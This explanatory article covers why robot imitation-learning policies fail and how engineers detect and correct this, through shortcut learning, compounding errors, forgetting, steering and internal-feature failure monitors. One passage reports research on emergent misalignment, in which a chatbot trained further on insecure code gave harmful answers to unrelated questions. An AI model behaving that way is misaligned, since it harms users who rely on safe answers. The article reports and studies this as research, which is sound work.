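Physical robots show the same kind of error. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulation, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, although that task appears only in a different part of the collection.

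Xing and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on features irrelevant to the task, such as the background or the camera angle. Each laboratory in the collection had its own room, cameras and short list of tasks. A policy can therefore infer a good deal about the robot's task from the view alone, and can score well in training while making little use of the instruction.

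They put a number on how much the view reveals. For two sets of recordings that share no camera views and no tasks, the measure is

Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of views and tasks inside the two sets, in bits. A value of 1 means that the view gives the task away completely, and 0 means that it gives no clue. If each set has one view and one task, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, every one of those contributes 2 bits to C for its set, which makes 8 in all, and Ī falls to a third. Variety inside each set weakens the false clue, provided that the views and tasks are mixed freely.

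The team then tested this on a real arm with π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence already trained on a large amount of robot data. They trained it further on two small sets of recordings, one showing a task filmed from camera position A and the other showing a different task filmed from position B. When they gave the instruction for the second task but used the camera at position A, the arm carried out the first task. Across such swapped pairings of instruction and camera, it succeeded at the instructed task 20 per cent of the time.

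The rules "do what the instruction says" and "do whatever goes with this view" both fit these recordings. Xing and colleagues suggest that training favoured the second rule because networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and because the images differed more between the sets than the wording of the instructions did. Their supporting analysis uses much simpler, linear models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for large VLAs.

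### How small errors grow over a task

A robot that makes a mistake has to continue from wherever the mistake left it, which may be somewhere no demonstrator ever went. Its errors can therefore compound, unlike those of an image classifier, which gets the same next photograph whether or not it mislabeled the last one. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error in imitation learning can grow with the square of a task's length.

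A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose that a task has T steps, and that the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step as long as it is in familiar situations. If the robot recovers from every error straight away, the probability is ε at every step, and the expected number of errors is

ε + ε + … + ε = εT.

Now suppose that the first error leaves the robot in unfamiliar territory, and that everything it does from then on is wrong. Its action at step t will be wrong if an error has happened at any step up to t. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is close to εt while εt is small. The expected number of errors over the whole task is the sum of these probabilities:

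ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2.

With one error in 10,000 actions (ε = 0.0001) and a task of 500 steps, a robot that recovers makes 0.05 errors per run on average, while one that never recovers makes about 12.3. Doubling the length of the task doubles the errors for the robot that recovers and roughly quadruples them for the one that doesn't.

About 95 per cent of runs would contain no error, so the average of 12.5 does not describe a typical run. In the other 5 per cent, the robot would go wrong at some point and stay wrong, for about half the run on average.

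Ross and Bagnell's result limits how much worse than the expert an imitating robot can do. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the robot's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT². Roughly, the robot has a chance of at most εT of ever going wrong, and going wrong can then add a penalty of at most T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the extra penalty does grow quadratically in some problems. Most household tasks probably fall between this worst case and full recovery, since a robot can pick up a dropped sleeve but cannot repair a broken cup.

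Engineers usually measure ε on held-out demonstrations, where the expert has kept everything in order, so the measurement is the same whether or not the robot can recover from a mistake. An engineer who knows only that ε is 0.0001 cannot tell whether to expect 0.05 errors or 12.5, which is 250 times as many.

### Neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently

Two policies can also have almost the same weights and the same measured error, yet perform very differently over a long run. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found this in simulated walking robots. They made the imitation problem as easy as they could. The expert was itself a neural network, neither its behaviour nor the simulated physics had any randomness, and the imitator trained on 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each.

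The imitator's prediction error fell smoothly during training, but its success at walking rose and fell, sometimes sharply between one update of the weights and the next. Block and colleagues took a checkpoint that walked well and changed its weights slightly in two directions that training might have taken. They ran each altered version 20 times. Prediction error changed gradually across these versions, while walking performance varied sharply with no clear pattern.

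Each update in training uses a small random sample of the recordings, which introduces slight errors into the weights. These errors hardly affect a single prediction, but over 1,000 steps they can change a walking robot's stride, then its posture, and sometimes make it fall. Researchers tried 278 variations of the training set-up. Changing the network's size or design did not remove these changes in behavior, and neither did an unlimited supply of fresh recordings. Larger samples and smaller updates helped, but they slowed training considerably.

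The easiest fix was to average the weights over recent updates. After each update, the computer sets the running average to βθ̄ + (1 − β)θ, where θ̄ is the old average, θ is the new set of weights and β is a number slightly below 1. The engineers then use the averaged weights for the policy. Averaging greatly reduced the swings in walking performance, with almost no drawback.

Shirt-folding performance may well be steadier than the simulated walker's, because a two-armed robot at a table does not fall over easily. But the experiment still gives engineers a good reason to test the exact checkpoint they plan to install, particularly in a fleet that receives new weights every few dozen training steps. Neither a good result from the previous version nor a low prediction error can safely replace that test.

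### When no movement is exactly right

Counting errors works well for a game played with buttons, where each action either matches the expert's or doesn't. The shirt-folding robot outputs 14 numbers, which will hardly ever match a person's exactly, so it matters how far off they are and whether the gap shrinks or grows.

Suppose a robot's hand is a thousandth of a millimetre out of place. If this error shrinks by 2 per cent at every step, it soon vanishes, but if it grows by 2 per cent, it is about 20,000 times larger after 500 steps, or 2 centimetres. This growth is exponential, and over long tasks it is much worse than growth with the square of the number of steps.

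Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors in imitating an expert can grow rapidly even when the machine is stable. Stable means that the effect of any small disturbance dies away quickly, both when the machine runs without control and when the expert controls it. The learner sees only the expert's recordings and does not know exactly how the machine responds to commands. For some tasks of this kind, the error of any smooth policy without randomness exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for every learning method that produces such a policy from the recordings alone.

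The proof uses two hypothetical machines, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady that expert's machine but would make the other unstable. There are too few recordings for the learner to tell which machine it has. Both machines are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that copies the expert's corrections closely enough to imitate well will therefore make one of the two machines unstable.

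Simchowitz and colleagues built such a system in simulation. At first, the learned policies produced smaller errors than sending the system random commands or none. By the end, random commands and no commands both did better than every learned policy, because their errors had not accumulated. The team also shows that when the machine itself may be unstable, as a two-legged robot is when nothing balances it, some tasks are beyond any method that learns only from expert recordings.

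These theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not that folding shirts is one of them. Many robots trained by imitation work, and the policies engineers use today tend not to meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Showing the robot how to recover

If the trouble comes from situations that no demonstrator entered, engineers can collect demonstrations in those situations. This is the idea of DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

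1. Engineers record an expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. They let the policy do the task and record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert specifies what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were all much alike and contained no mistakes to recover from. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no example of what to do when pressed against one and often stayed stuck there. DAgger added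 examples of what to do in that position.

The method can reduce the growth from T² to T. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one policy from the series incurs a total penalty at most about uεT higher than the expert's. Here ε is now the error rate of the best policy the training could have found, measured in the situations the robot itself reached, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. The value of u is small for a dropped sleeve but may be as large as T for a broken cup, in which case the bound grows as T² again. The proof also requires strong convexity, a mathematical condition on the training error that does not hold for the weights of a neural network, so the bound is a useful guide for modern robots but is not guaranteed to hold.

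RECAP's interventions and HG-DAgger belong to a family of methods that all require someone who knows the right action and require letting the robot get into trouble. De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained driving policy would reach. Corrections also cover only the trouble that arises while someone is watching, so learning to free a sleeve caught on the basket in one laundry gives a robot no practice with a basket that has a cat in it.

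### Committing to several movements at once

A policy can compute a series of actions and carry out several before looking again. Roboticists call this action chunking. The shirt-folding robot in *ALOE* does this, five actions at a time.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that chunking slowed the growth of errors in their simulated system. Diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a movement, did better than plain imitation, and carrying out chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. Simchowitz and colleagues argue that diffusion policies help even when the expert has only one way of doing a task, whereas robot builders had usually justified them by their ability to represent several.

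The Toronto student reports a larger effect. The team's first controller replanned at every step, averaged its overlapping plans, and succeeded on about 30 per cent of navigation tasks. When the robot carried out all 50 actions before replanning, it succeeded every time. According to the student, a policy with no memory can choose conflicting actions from one moment to the next. Halfway through a doorway, for instance, the robot might act as though the door were still closed and collide with it. The comparison changed both the averaging and the number of actions carried out before replanning, so it doesn't show how much chunking alone contributed.

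Chunking also reduces the number of decisions. A task of 500 steps needs only ten decisions if each chunk covers 50 steps. This helps only if a chunk is not much more likely to go wrong than a single action.

Running a full chunk reduces safety because the policy cannot respond to anything new until the chunk ends. The student compares it to walking for about two seconds with closed eyes. If a child puts a hand on the shirt during that time, only the designed parts of the machine, such as the force limit, can protect the child. Short chunks, like *ALOE*'s five actions, let the robot react sooner but lose some of the benefit of chunking.

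### More varied data

Engineers can also vary the training data so that the wrong rule fits it less well. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the character go for it much more often, and Langosco and colleagues found that more variation helped further. A few cases can be enough when they separate two things that had always gone together.

The problem was harder to fix in their maze. The network had learned to head for the upper right corner, where there was always a piece of cheese. The researchers retrained it with the cheese scattered over larger and larger areas around the corner, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

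Xing and colleagues fixed most of their robot arm's problem with a similar step, adding recordings of a third object from both camera positions so that the view no longer predicted the task so well. In a separate attempt, they collected no new recordings and used an image-generating model to redraw each existing one as it would have looked from the other camera position. People scored how far the arm followed the camera view instead of the instruction, with 0 meaning not at all.

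| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera position each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object seen from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| Plus redrawn camera views | 0.15 | 55% |

The extra recordings removed the shortcut, but the arm still failed a quarter of the time, so it had difficulties besides following the instruction. Xing and colleagues describe their real-world tests as limited in scale.

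Adding variety to the training data can make a robot perform worse if each variation appears with only one task. In a simulated version of the experiment, the team raised the number of camera views from two to ten, which would count as more diversity, but gave each task its own view. Success with swapped pairings fell to zero for the VLA they tested, because each view now identified a single task.

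Variation in the expert's movements also helps limit growing errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path and the expert reliably steers back to it. Demonstrators who always work neatly may therefore produce worse training data than those who sometimes start from an awkward position.

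Engineers can change how much weight training gives to different environments. They usually train a policy to maximise its average reward over many randomly varied environments, so it can score well even if it performs badly in rare ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares this with training that concentrates on environments with high regret, where the policy earns much less than the best possible policy would. In simple grid worlds, average-reward training still produced goal misgeneralisation, while current regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the policy described in the theory.

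Varied data can also produce abilities that nobody planned. After training on 22 household tasks, the Toronto student's model would back up and try again when it failed to grasp an object, although the student says no demonstration showed this. Retrying is useful because it moves a robot from the T² case towards the T case. But the team discovered it by watching test runs, and could not tell beforehand whether the extra tasks would produce this habit or an unwanted one.

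### Hiding the misleading clue

When engineers know which input is causing trouble, they can withhold it. The Toronto team hid the joint positions from the network during part of its training, at first 60 per cent of the time, which forced it to rely on the cameras. De Haan and colleagues developed a more systematic version. They trained one network to act with any combination of its inputs hidden, which for 10 inputs means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. They found the best combination either by running the resulting policies and comparing their rewards, or by asking an expert about situations where the policies disagreed most. In their tests, this resolved the confusion with far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger needed.

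Their search works on a short list of separate inputs, such as speed, position and previous action. A camera image is not already divided into inputs like these, so an engineer must first find a way to divide it into meaningful parts. The Toronto team knew to hide the joint positions only because they had watched the robot jitter. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment take shortcuts, but they acknowledge that they did not identify which ones.

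## What else changes when a robot learns something new?

Most ways to correct a robot's behavior involve more training, which changes weights that the robot also uses for other tasks. Training it to handle collars better can therefore change how it picks up a cup. Engineers will test the collar handling they set out to change, but they may not think to check whether the robot still picks up cups the same way.

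When a robot loses an earlier ability through later training, researchers call it forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting if the loss is severe. Later training can also improve an old skill, or produce behaviour that nobody was trying to teach.

### Two lessons that share a weight

The gradient of an error is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives how fast the error rises as that weight rises. Training on a new task moves the weights a small distance against the new task's gradient, g_new. If the step has size η, the error on an old task changes by about

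ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new).

The inner product in brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, it is positive and the new lesson also improves the old skill. If they oppose each other, it is negative and the old skill gets worse. If they are at right angles, it is zero and the old skill hardly changes.

A simple policy might have only two weights and compute its action as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are sensor readings. If the weights are w = (1, 0), the policy gives the right action, 1, in an old situation where the readings are (1, 1). In a new situation where the readings are (1, 0), the right action is 0.5, but the policy gives 1.

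Training here reduces half the squared error, whose gradient is (action − target) times the readings. In the new situation, the gradient is 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0), so one step of size 1 changes the weights to (0.5, 0). The policy now correctly gives 0.5 in the new situation, but it also gives 0.5 in the old one, where it should give 1.

Weights of (0.5, 0.5) would have been right in both situations. The new lesson could not produce them because its second reading was 0, so it had no effect on w₂.

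The rule above does not predict this damage because it holds only for small steps. The old action was exactly right at the start, so g_old was zero and the rule gives no change, but the old error rose from 0 to 0.125. With a step of size 0.5, the weights first move to (0.75, 0), where g_old is (−0.25, −0.25) and g_new is (0.25, 0). These gradients oppose each other, and the rule predicts that a second step of the same size will add about 0.031 to the old error, while the actual increase is 0.039.

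For a skill that a robot has already mastered, the curvature of the error matters more than its slope. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, approximate the damage to old tasks as ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F measures how sensitive those tasks are to changes in each direction. In the example, this gives exactly 0.125. An engineer who compared only the gradients before training would have seen no conflict.

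### Five lessons in a row

Forgetting is severe on physical robots when engineers teach tasks one after another and take no precautions. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues taught five one-armed tasks and, separately, five two-armed tasks to π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Each task had 300 to 500 demonstrations, and training on each one started from the weights left by the previous task. The table gives scores out of 100 for the one-armed tasks, in the order they were taught. Replay means mixing some recordings of earlier tasks into the training data.

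| Task | Trained on this task alone | After all five, no replay | After all five, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push box | 85 | 85 | 95 |

The average score without replay was 31.4. On the two-armed tasks it was 38.3, mostly from the last one or two tasks. Folding a T-shirt was the fourth task in that sequence. After training on one more task, packing a bag, the policy scored 50 on T-shirt folding, compared with 76.7 for a policy trained only on T-shirts.

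These scores, like Wang and colleagues' scores for making tea, give credit for partial progress. In the bowl-stacking task, a robot gets a quarter of the marks for bringing its gripper within three centimetres of the yellow bowl, so a score of 20 can mean that it never stacked anything.

Forgetting can also remove one part of a movement. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, ran π0.5 on a two-armed robot whose hardware may have differed slightly from that of the robots it had trained on. The model usually reached for the object named in the instruction but never grasped it. After further training on 30 demonstrations of picking up red and green cubes, a little over two minutes of recordings in all, it picked up the right cube 65 per cent of the time.

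When Garg and colleagues asked the robot to pick up an object and place it somewhere, however, the robot no longer tried to do the placing. The original policy had at least moved towards the right container after a failed grasp in 5 of 20 trials, while the retrained one never did. The number of trials was small, but a simulated version with 50 runs per task gave a similar result. After the policy learned to stack two blocks in either order, its average success on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8 to 16.6 per cent, and six of the ten fell to zero.

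### Do large models resist forgetting?

Two papers from March 2026 report more encouraging results, both from simulation. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* trained policies on sequences of ten tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated table-top tasks. When about 20 per cent of each old task's data was kept for replay during later training, success on old tasks fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and rose slightly for π0. It dropped by 13 to 25 points for three small networks trained from scratch.

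This resistance to forgetting depended on replay. Without it, π0 lost about 70 points and GR00T N1.5 about 75 on one of the task sets when trained on one task after another. According to the paper's introduction, replaying 2 per cent of the data often gives zero forgetting, but in its results the loss at that level was around 10 to 20 points. That is still much less than the 40 to 50 points that the small networks lost.

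Hu and colleagues found almost no forgetting without any replay. They trained a simulated arm by reward on one task after another, and its performance on old tasks fell by an average of less than 2 points in each of their three main task sets. In one set, they also removed parts of the method to see which mattered.

| Version | Average success at the end | Average loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
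| Full method | 81.2% | 0.3 points |
| Demonstrations instead of reward | 29.9% | 78.7 points |
| Much smaller network | 13.1% | 11.4 points |
| All weights free to change | 7.3% | 40.9 points |

(The small network had less to lose, because it learned the new tasks badly in the first place.)

Training by reward helps because it changes how likely the robot is to repeat movements it already tries. Imitation makes the demonstrator's movements more likely, even those the policy would hardly ever have made, and this can require a much larger change to the weights.

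Size may help for a geometric reason. In a model with d weights, two random directions of change, each of length 1, have an inner product of roughly 1/√d. That is about 0.7 for two weights but 0.0001 for 100 million, so a random new lesson would barely affect an old one. Real lessons are not random, since folding a towel and folding a shirt share many movements. Hu and colleagues therefore measured how sensitive the earlier tasks were to changes in the direction of the new task's gradient. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sensitivity was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

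The last row of the table concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes the original weights W₀ and trains only a correction to them: W = W₀ + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 262,000 if B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Hu and colleagues found that a much larger correction, with 512 columns in B and 512 rows in A, prevented forgetting almost as well. They think LoRA works partly by stopping a few layers of the network from changing far more than the rest.

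The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. All of them found that a large policy forgot much of what it had learned when it was trained on demonstrations of one task after another without replay. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests understate the problem, because the tasks resemble one another and may have been in the model's original training data. The evidence for the method that avoided forgetting without replay comes from simulation, so a robot maker would still have to test it on real arms.

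### Forgotten skills can come back quickly

A robot that fails at an old task may still have most of what it needs to do it. The LIBERO researchers retrained π0 on tasks it appeared to have forgotten, starting with the image and language part of the network as it was after training on the later task. π0 regained its best performance in 6 to 11 per cent of the original number of training steps. A small network that had been trained from scratch needed 33 to 187 per cent, so relearning often took longer than the original learning.

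This result is encouraging for makers who want a robot to keep its skills, but less so for those trying to remove a bad habit. Suppose engineers retrain a shirt-folding robot until it stops tugging at the basket. If habits behave as skills did in this experiment, the tugging could return after brief training on something else. The experiment did not test that, but it does show that poor performance on a task is weak evidence that the weights have lost the ability to do it.

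### Replaying old lessons

Replay works in the two-weight example. If training alternates between the two situations in small steps, the weights approach (0.5, 0.5), the only pair that is right in both. RECAP starts each round from the pre-trained checkpoint and trains on everything collected so far. This has a similar effect, because old and new recordings shape the weights together.

Zhu and colleagues' version needed few old recordings. They kept a store equal in size to 20 per cent of one task's recordings and divided it equally among all earlier tasks. By the fifth one-armed task, the store held 25 of the original 500 recordings of each earlier task. One training step in five used the store. The average score was 97.2 on both sets of tasks.

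Keeping only a tenth of those old recordings worked nearly as well, but how often the robot trained on them mattered a great deal. When one training step in 20 used old recordings, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21.1 points. When half the steps used them, scores on earlier tasks improved, but the robot learned new tasks less well.

Learning the tasks in sequence with replay also beat training on all five at once for the same number of steps. Joint training averaged 82.6 with one arm and 83.2 with two. Replay's lead with one arm comes almost entirely from the button task, where joint training scored 33.3, so it may reflect one bad outcome more than the method. With two arms, replay did better on every task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that tasks interfere more when a policy learns them all together. Their experiments used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results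 would vary if they trained the same policies again.

Settings that worked on one sequence of tasks failed on another. When the researchers alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, ten in all, training on the one-armed tasks badly damaged the two-armed skills. They think training with an idle second arm taught the network to suppress that arm's movements. They replayed old recordings more often and drew twice as many from two-armed tasks, which cut the average loss to 2.7 points.

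Even the scaling of the robot's actions affected what it remembered. Policies usually output actions on a standard scale, which software converts into joint movements using the range found in the training data. If that range changes from task to task, the same output produces a different movement. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the range from the first task for all later tasks.

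A company that buys a pre-trained VLA may not have the original recordings to replay. Garg and colleagues used the original policy to generate new ones. They gave it pick-and-place instructions on their robot, discarded attempts that made unsafe contact or never approached the right object, and kept recordings of the rest. They then trained the policy on an equal mixture of these recordings and the cube demonstrations.

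The recorded attempts all failed because the original policy could not grasp anything on this robot, but they preserved the movement towards the container, while the demonstrations supplied the grasp. Success at pick-and-place rose from 0 to 55 per cent, and with the cubes from 65 to 90 per cent. The robot also developed a new fault. It sometimes picked an object up again after placing it, because none of the recordings showed what to do next.

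### Protecting the weights

Engineers can instead limit how far the weights move. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally to the old situation. If the penalty counts as much as the new lesson, training stops at (0.75, 0). The policy is then wrong by 0.25 in both situations, because the penalty has halved both the damage and the learning.

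EWC worked poorly in both simulated studies. In the LIBERO experiments without replay, it reduced π0's loss on one task set from about 70 points to 61. For GR00T N1.5, it did not reduce the loss, and the robot learned the new tasks less well. Hu and colleagues' policies hardly forgot anything even without EWC, so the penalty mainly hindered them. Average success on their first task set was 66.1 per cent with EWC and 81.2 per cent without it. Averaging old and new weights lowered success by about as much.

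Giving each task its own additional weights prevents forgetting completely, because later training never changes those weights. But it also stops training on one task from improving performance on another. Hu and colleagues scored 79.6 per cent with this method on the same task set, close to the result of simply training in sequence, but the robot became no better at tasks it had not practised.

### Asked to push, the robot picks up

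Replay and protected weights both require engineers to know which skills they want to keep. Garg and colleagues also tested two skills they had left out of the further training: pushing objects, and pouring or turning them over. They compared the policy that had rehearsed its own attempts with one trained on human demonstrations for both picking up and pick-and-place. Six people judged videos without knowing which policy each showed.

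When told to push something, the policy trained only on human demonstrations went to the right object in 82 per cent of trials but attempted a push in only 38 per cent. In 43 per cent, it picked the container up instead. The policy that had rehearsed its own attempts tried to push in 82 per cent of trials. On the tasks the engineers had trained, however, the first policy did as well or slightly better, and it was much better at putting laundry in a basket. Someone who tested only those tasks would have chosen the first policy without noticing that it often picked things up when told to push them.

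This side effect occurred on a physical robot, and it could matter outside a laboratory. For example, a robot asked to slide a full pan aside might lift it instead, choosing the right object but a more dangerous action.

### The air fryer

Training can also give a robot abilities that engineers did not specifically teach. In *π0.7* (2026), which announced a new VLA, Physical Intelligence describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and engineers then used those spoken instructions to train a second policy that could give the instructions itself.

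The same model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although Physical Intelligence had collected no laundry data on those arms. The company writes that this happened "to our surprise". The model's success rate matched that of expert operators using the arms for this task for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience controlling robots remotely, and they had recorded the original shirt-folding demonstrations on a smaller robot.

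Its makers wanted a model that generalises. They trained it on successes, failures and videos of people, with labels for the speed and quality of each attempt, according to the accompanying paper (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). When the robot works, engineers can ask for fast, high-quality movements without mistakes. But its makers did not choose air fryers as a skill, and they discovered this one by trying it.

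Whether it counts as a new ability depends on what was in the training data. After a long search, the company's engineers found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some related recordings in DROID, an open collection of robot data. They think the rest of the ability came from images and text on the web. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that engineers are unlikely to be able to list a robot's undiscovered abilities by going through the recordings, since they could not easily trace one they had already seen.

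### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Language models provide a more worrying example. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a chatbot trained further on insecure computer code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this spread from one narrow fault to much wider changes in behaviour.

According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the extent of the change varies between test questions, and the model's internal activity before the narrow training can help predict which answers will suffer. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Other researchers had reported that a little further training reverses the damage, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled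 for the length of the answers.

A VLA usually begins as a model trained on images and text, so a similar effect in robots is plausible. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) examines this question in models that handle images as well as words. But harmful answers from a chatbot do not show that a robot taught one careless movement would become careless in general. Garg and colleagues' robot is a closer comparison. It lost skills and applied the wrong one, but nothing in their results suggests that it became harmful in general.

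### Mistakes in a stored history

Behaviour can spread without any change to a robot's weights if the robot consults a record of its past attempts, as in the method Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *VLRLA*. They report that stored experience improves performance on real robots as well as in simulation. Bad behaviour can spread the same way. Suppose a person marks a shirt as well folded when its collar is hidden underneath. The robot may repeat that fold, and each time the person makes the same mistake, another misleading entry is added to the record.

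If each bad entry leads to an average of m more, one original mistake produces an average of 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) bad entries, as long as m is below 1. That is two entries when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit. Robots that share their records could pass the fold to robots that never saw the badly marked shirt.

This is an inference from how such systems work, not a result from a physical robot. Engineers could test it by planting one false entry in a robot's history and counting the bad folds that follow.

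## Can engineers read the behaviour from inside the model?

Engineers can print every weight in a robot's VLA and repeat its arithmetic step by step, but they cannot read off what the robot will do from the weights, because engineers can learn very little from them by inspection. With the one-metre stopping rule, reading the code was enough to predict the robot's behaviour.

This is partly because training spreads each experience over many weights that the network also uses for other tasks. The outcome also depends on the physical world. The same 14 numbers that make the robot lay a dry sleeve flat may make it drag a wet one off the table. Even someone who fully understood the network would still have to predict cloth, friction and people.

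Researchers can get partial answers by looking for meaningful patterns inside the network, tracing behaviour back to particular demonstrations, comparing checkpoints from before and after an update, or proving that a network cannot produce certain outputs.

### Why one number means so little

A network's weights stay fixed while the robot works, but each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that changes with every camera image. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that a single activation rarely stands for one thing, such as "gripper near the bowl", because of superposition. A policy represents far more things than a layer has activations, so each thing becomes a pattern across several activations, and each activation takes part in many patterns.

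For example, a layer with only two numbers could represent three things as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A first number of −0.5 fits two of the three patterns. Someone who reads both numbers can tell the patterns apart, but only if few of them occur together. All three at equal strength add up to (0, 0), which is the same as having none of them present.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find such patterns without being told what they mean. It approximates a list of activations x as

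x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ,

where b is a constant, each uᵢ is a pattern and each αᵢ is its strength, which is never negative. One common form of training makes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + … + αₘ) small. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy and the second penalises using many patterns at once. Researchers call the patterns features. They name a feature by looking at the moments when it is active, then often test the name by steering, which means forcing the feature to a high value while the robot works.

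### Steering a robot from the inside

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no autoencoder. Many neurons in a VLA add a fixed list of numbers to their layer's output, and researchers can check which words the list favours in the model's vocabulary. The team picked groups of neurons that favoured words such as "slow" or "fast" and held their activity at a constant value. In simulation, fixing the "fast" groups moved the robot's hand 28 per cent further on average than fixing the "slow" groups did.

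When a real robot arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, turning up the neurons associated with "low" produced the lowest paths, but turning up those for "high" changed little. Similarly, in the speed test, steering towards "slow" had an effect, but steering towards "fast" had hardly any. The arm always carried out the unmodified movements in that test, though, and the researchers only calculated what the steered policy would have done. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering the neurons.

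In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) could interpret 95 of 120 randomly chosen features. One was active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. When they turned it up in simulation, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Turning up a feature for carrying things made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one run it pushed the basket out of the way.

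Most features were much narrower. Swann and colleagues classed between 89 and 99.6 per cent of the features as memorised, depending on the model and its training data, meaning they respond to particular recordings or scenes. These figures come from an automatic classifier trained on only 30 hand-labelled examples per dataset.

Ahmed and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They say that Swann and colleagues averaged the activations for each camera frame before looking for features, and that people then named the features by inspection. Ahmed and colleagues kept the activations separate and picked names from a fixed list of concepts. They accepted a name only if the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the time the feature was active, including in runs not used to choose the name, and many features met this standard.

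Their steering results show that a feature can reliably predict a movement but fail to produce it when forced. In OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, forcing one feature made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92 per cent of steps for 12 of 14 movements, compared with at most 25 per cent before. In π0.5, forcing a feature moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. Forcing a feature that reliably predicted movement in one direction cut movement that way from 36 to 6 per cent of steps.

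### An alarm that gives reasons

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor called MIND to distinguish such cases. If the feature for "about to close" is on while the feature for "near the bowl" is off, MIND reports that the policy decided to close too early.

The alarm score is a weighted sum, s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where each z records how much a named feature has been on, or how often it has switched on and off, over the last few moments. The researchers set the w values using earlier successes and failures. Because the score is a sum, they can see how much each feature contributed to it.

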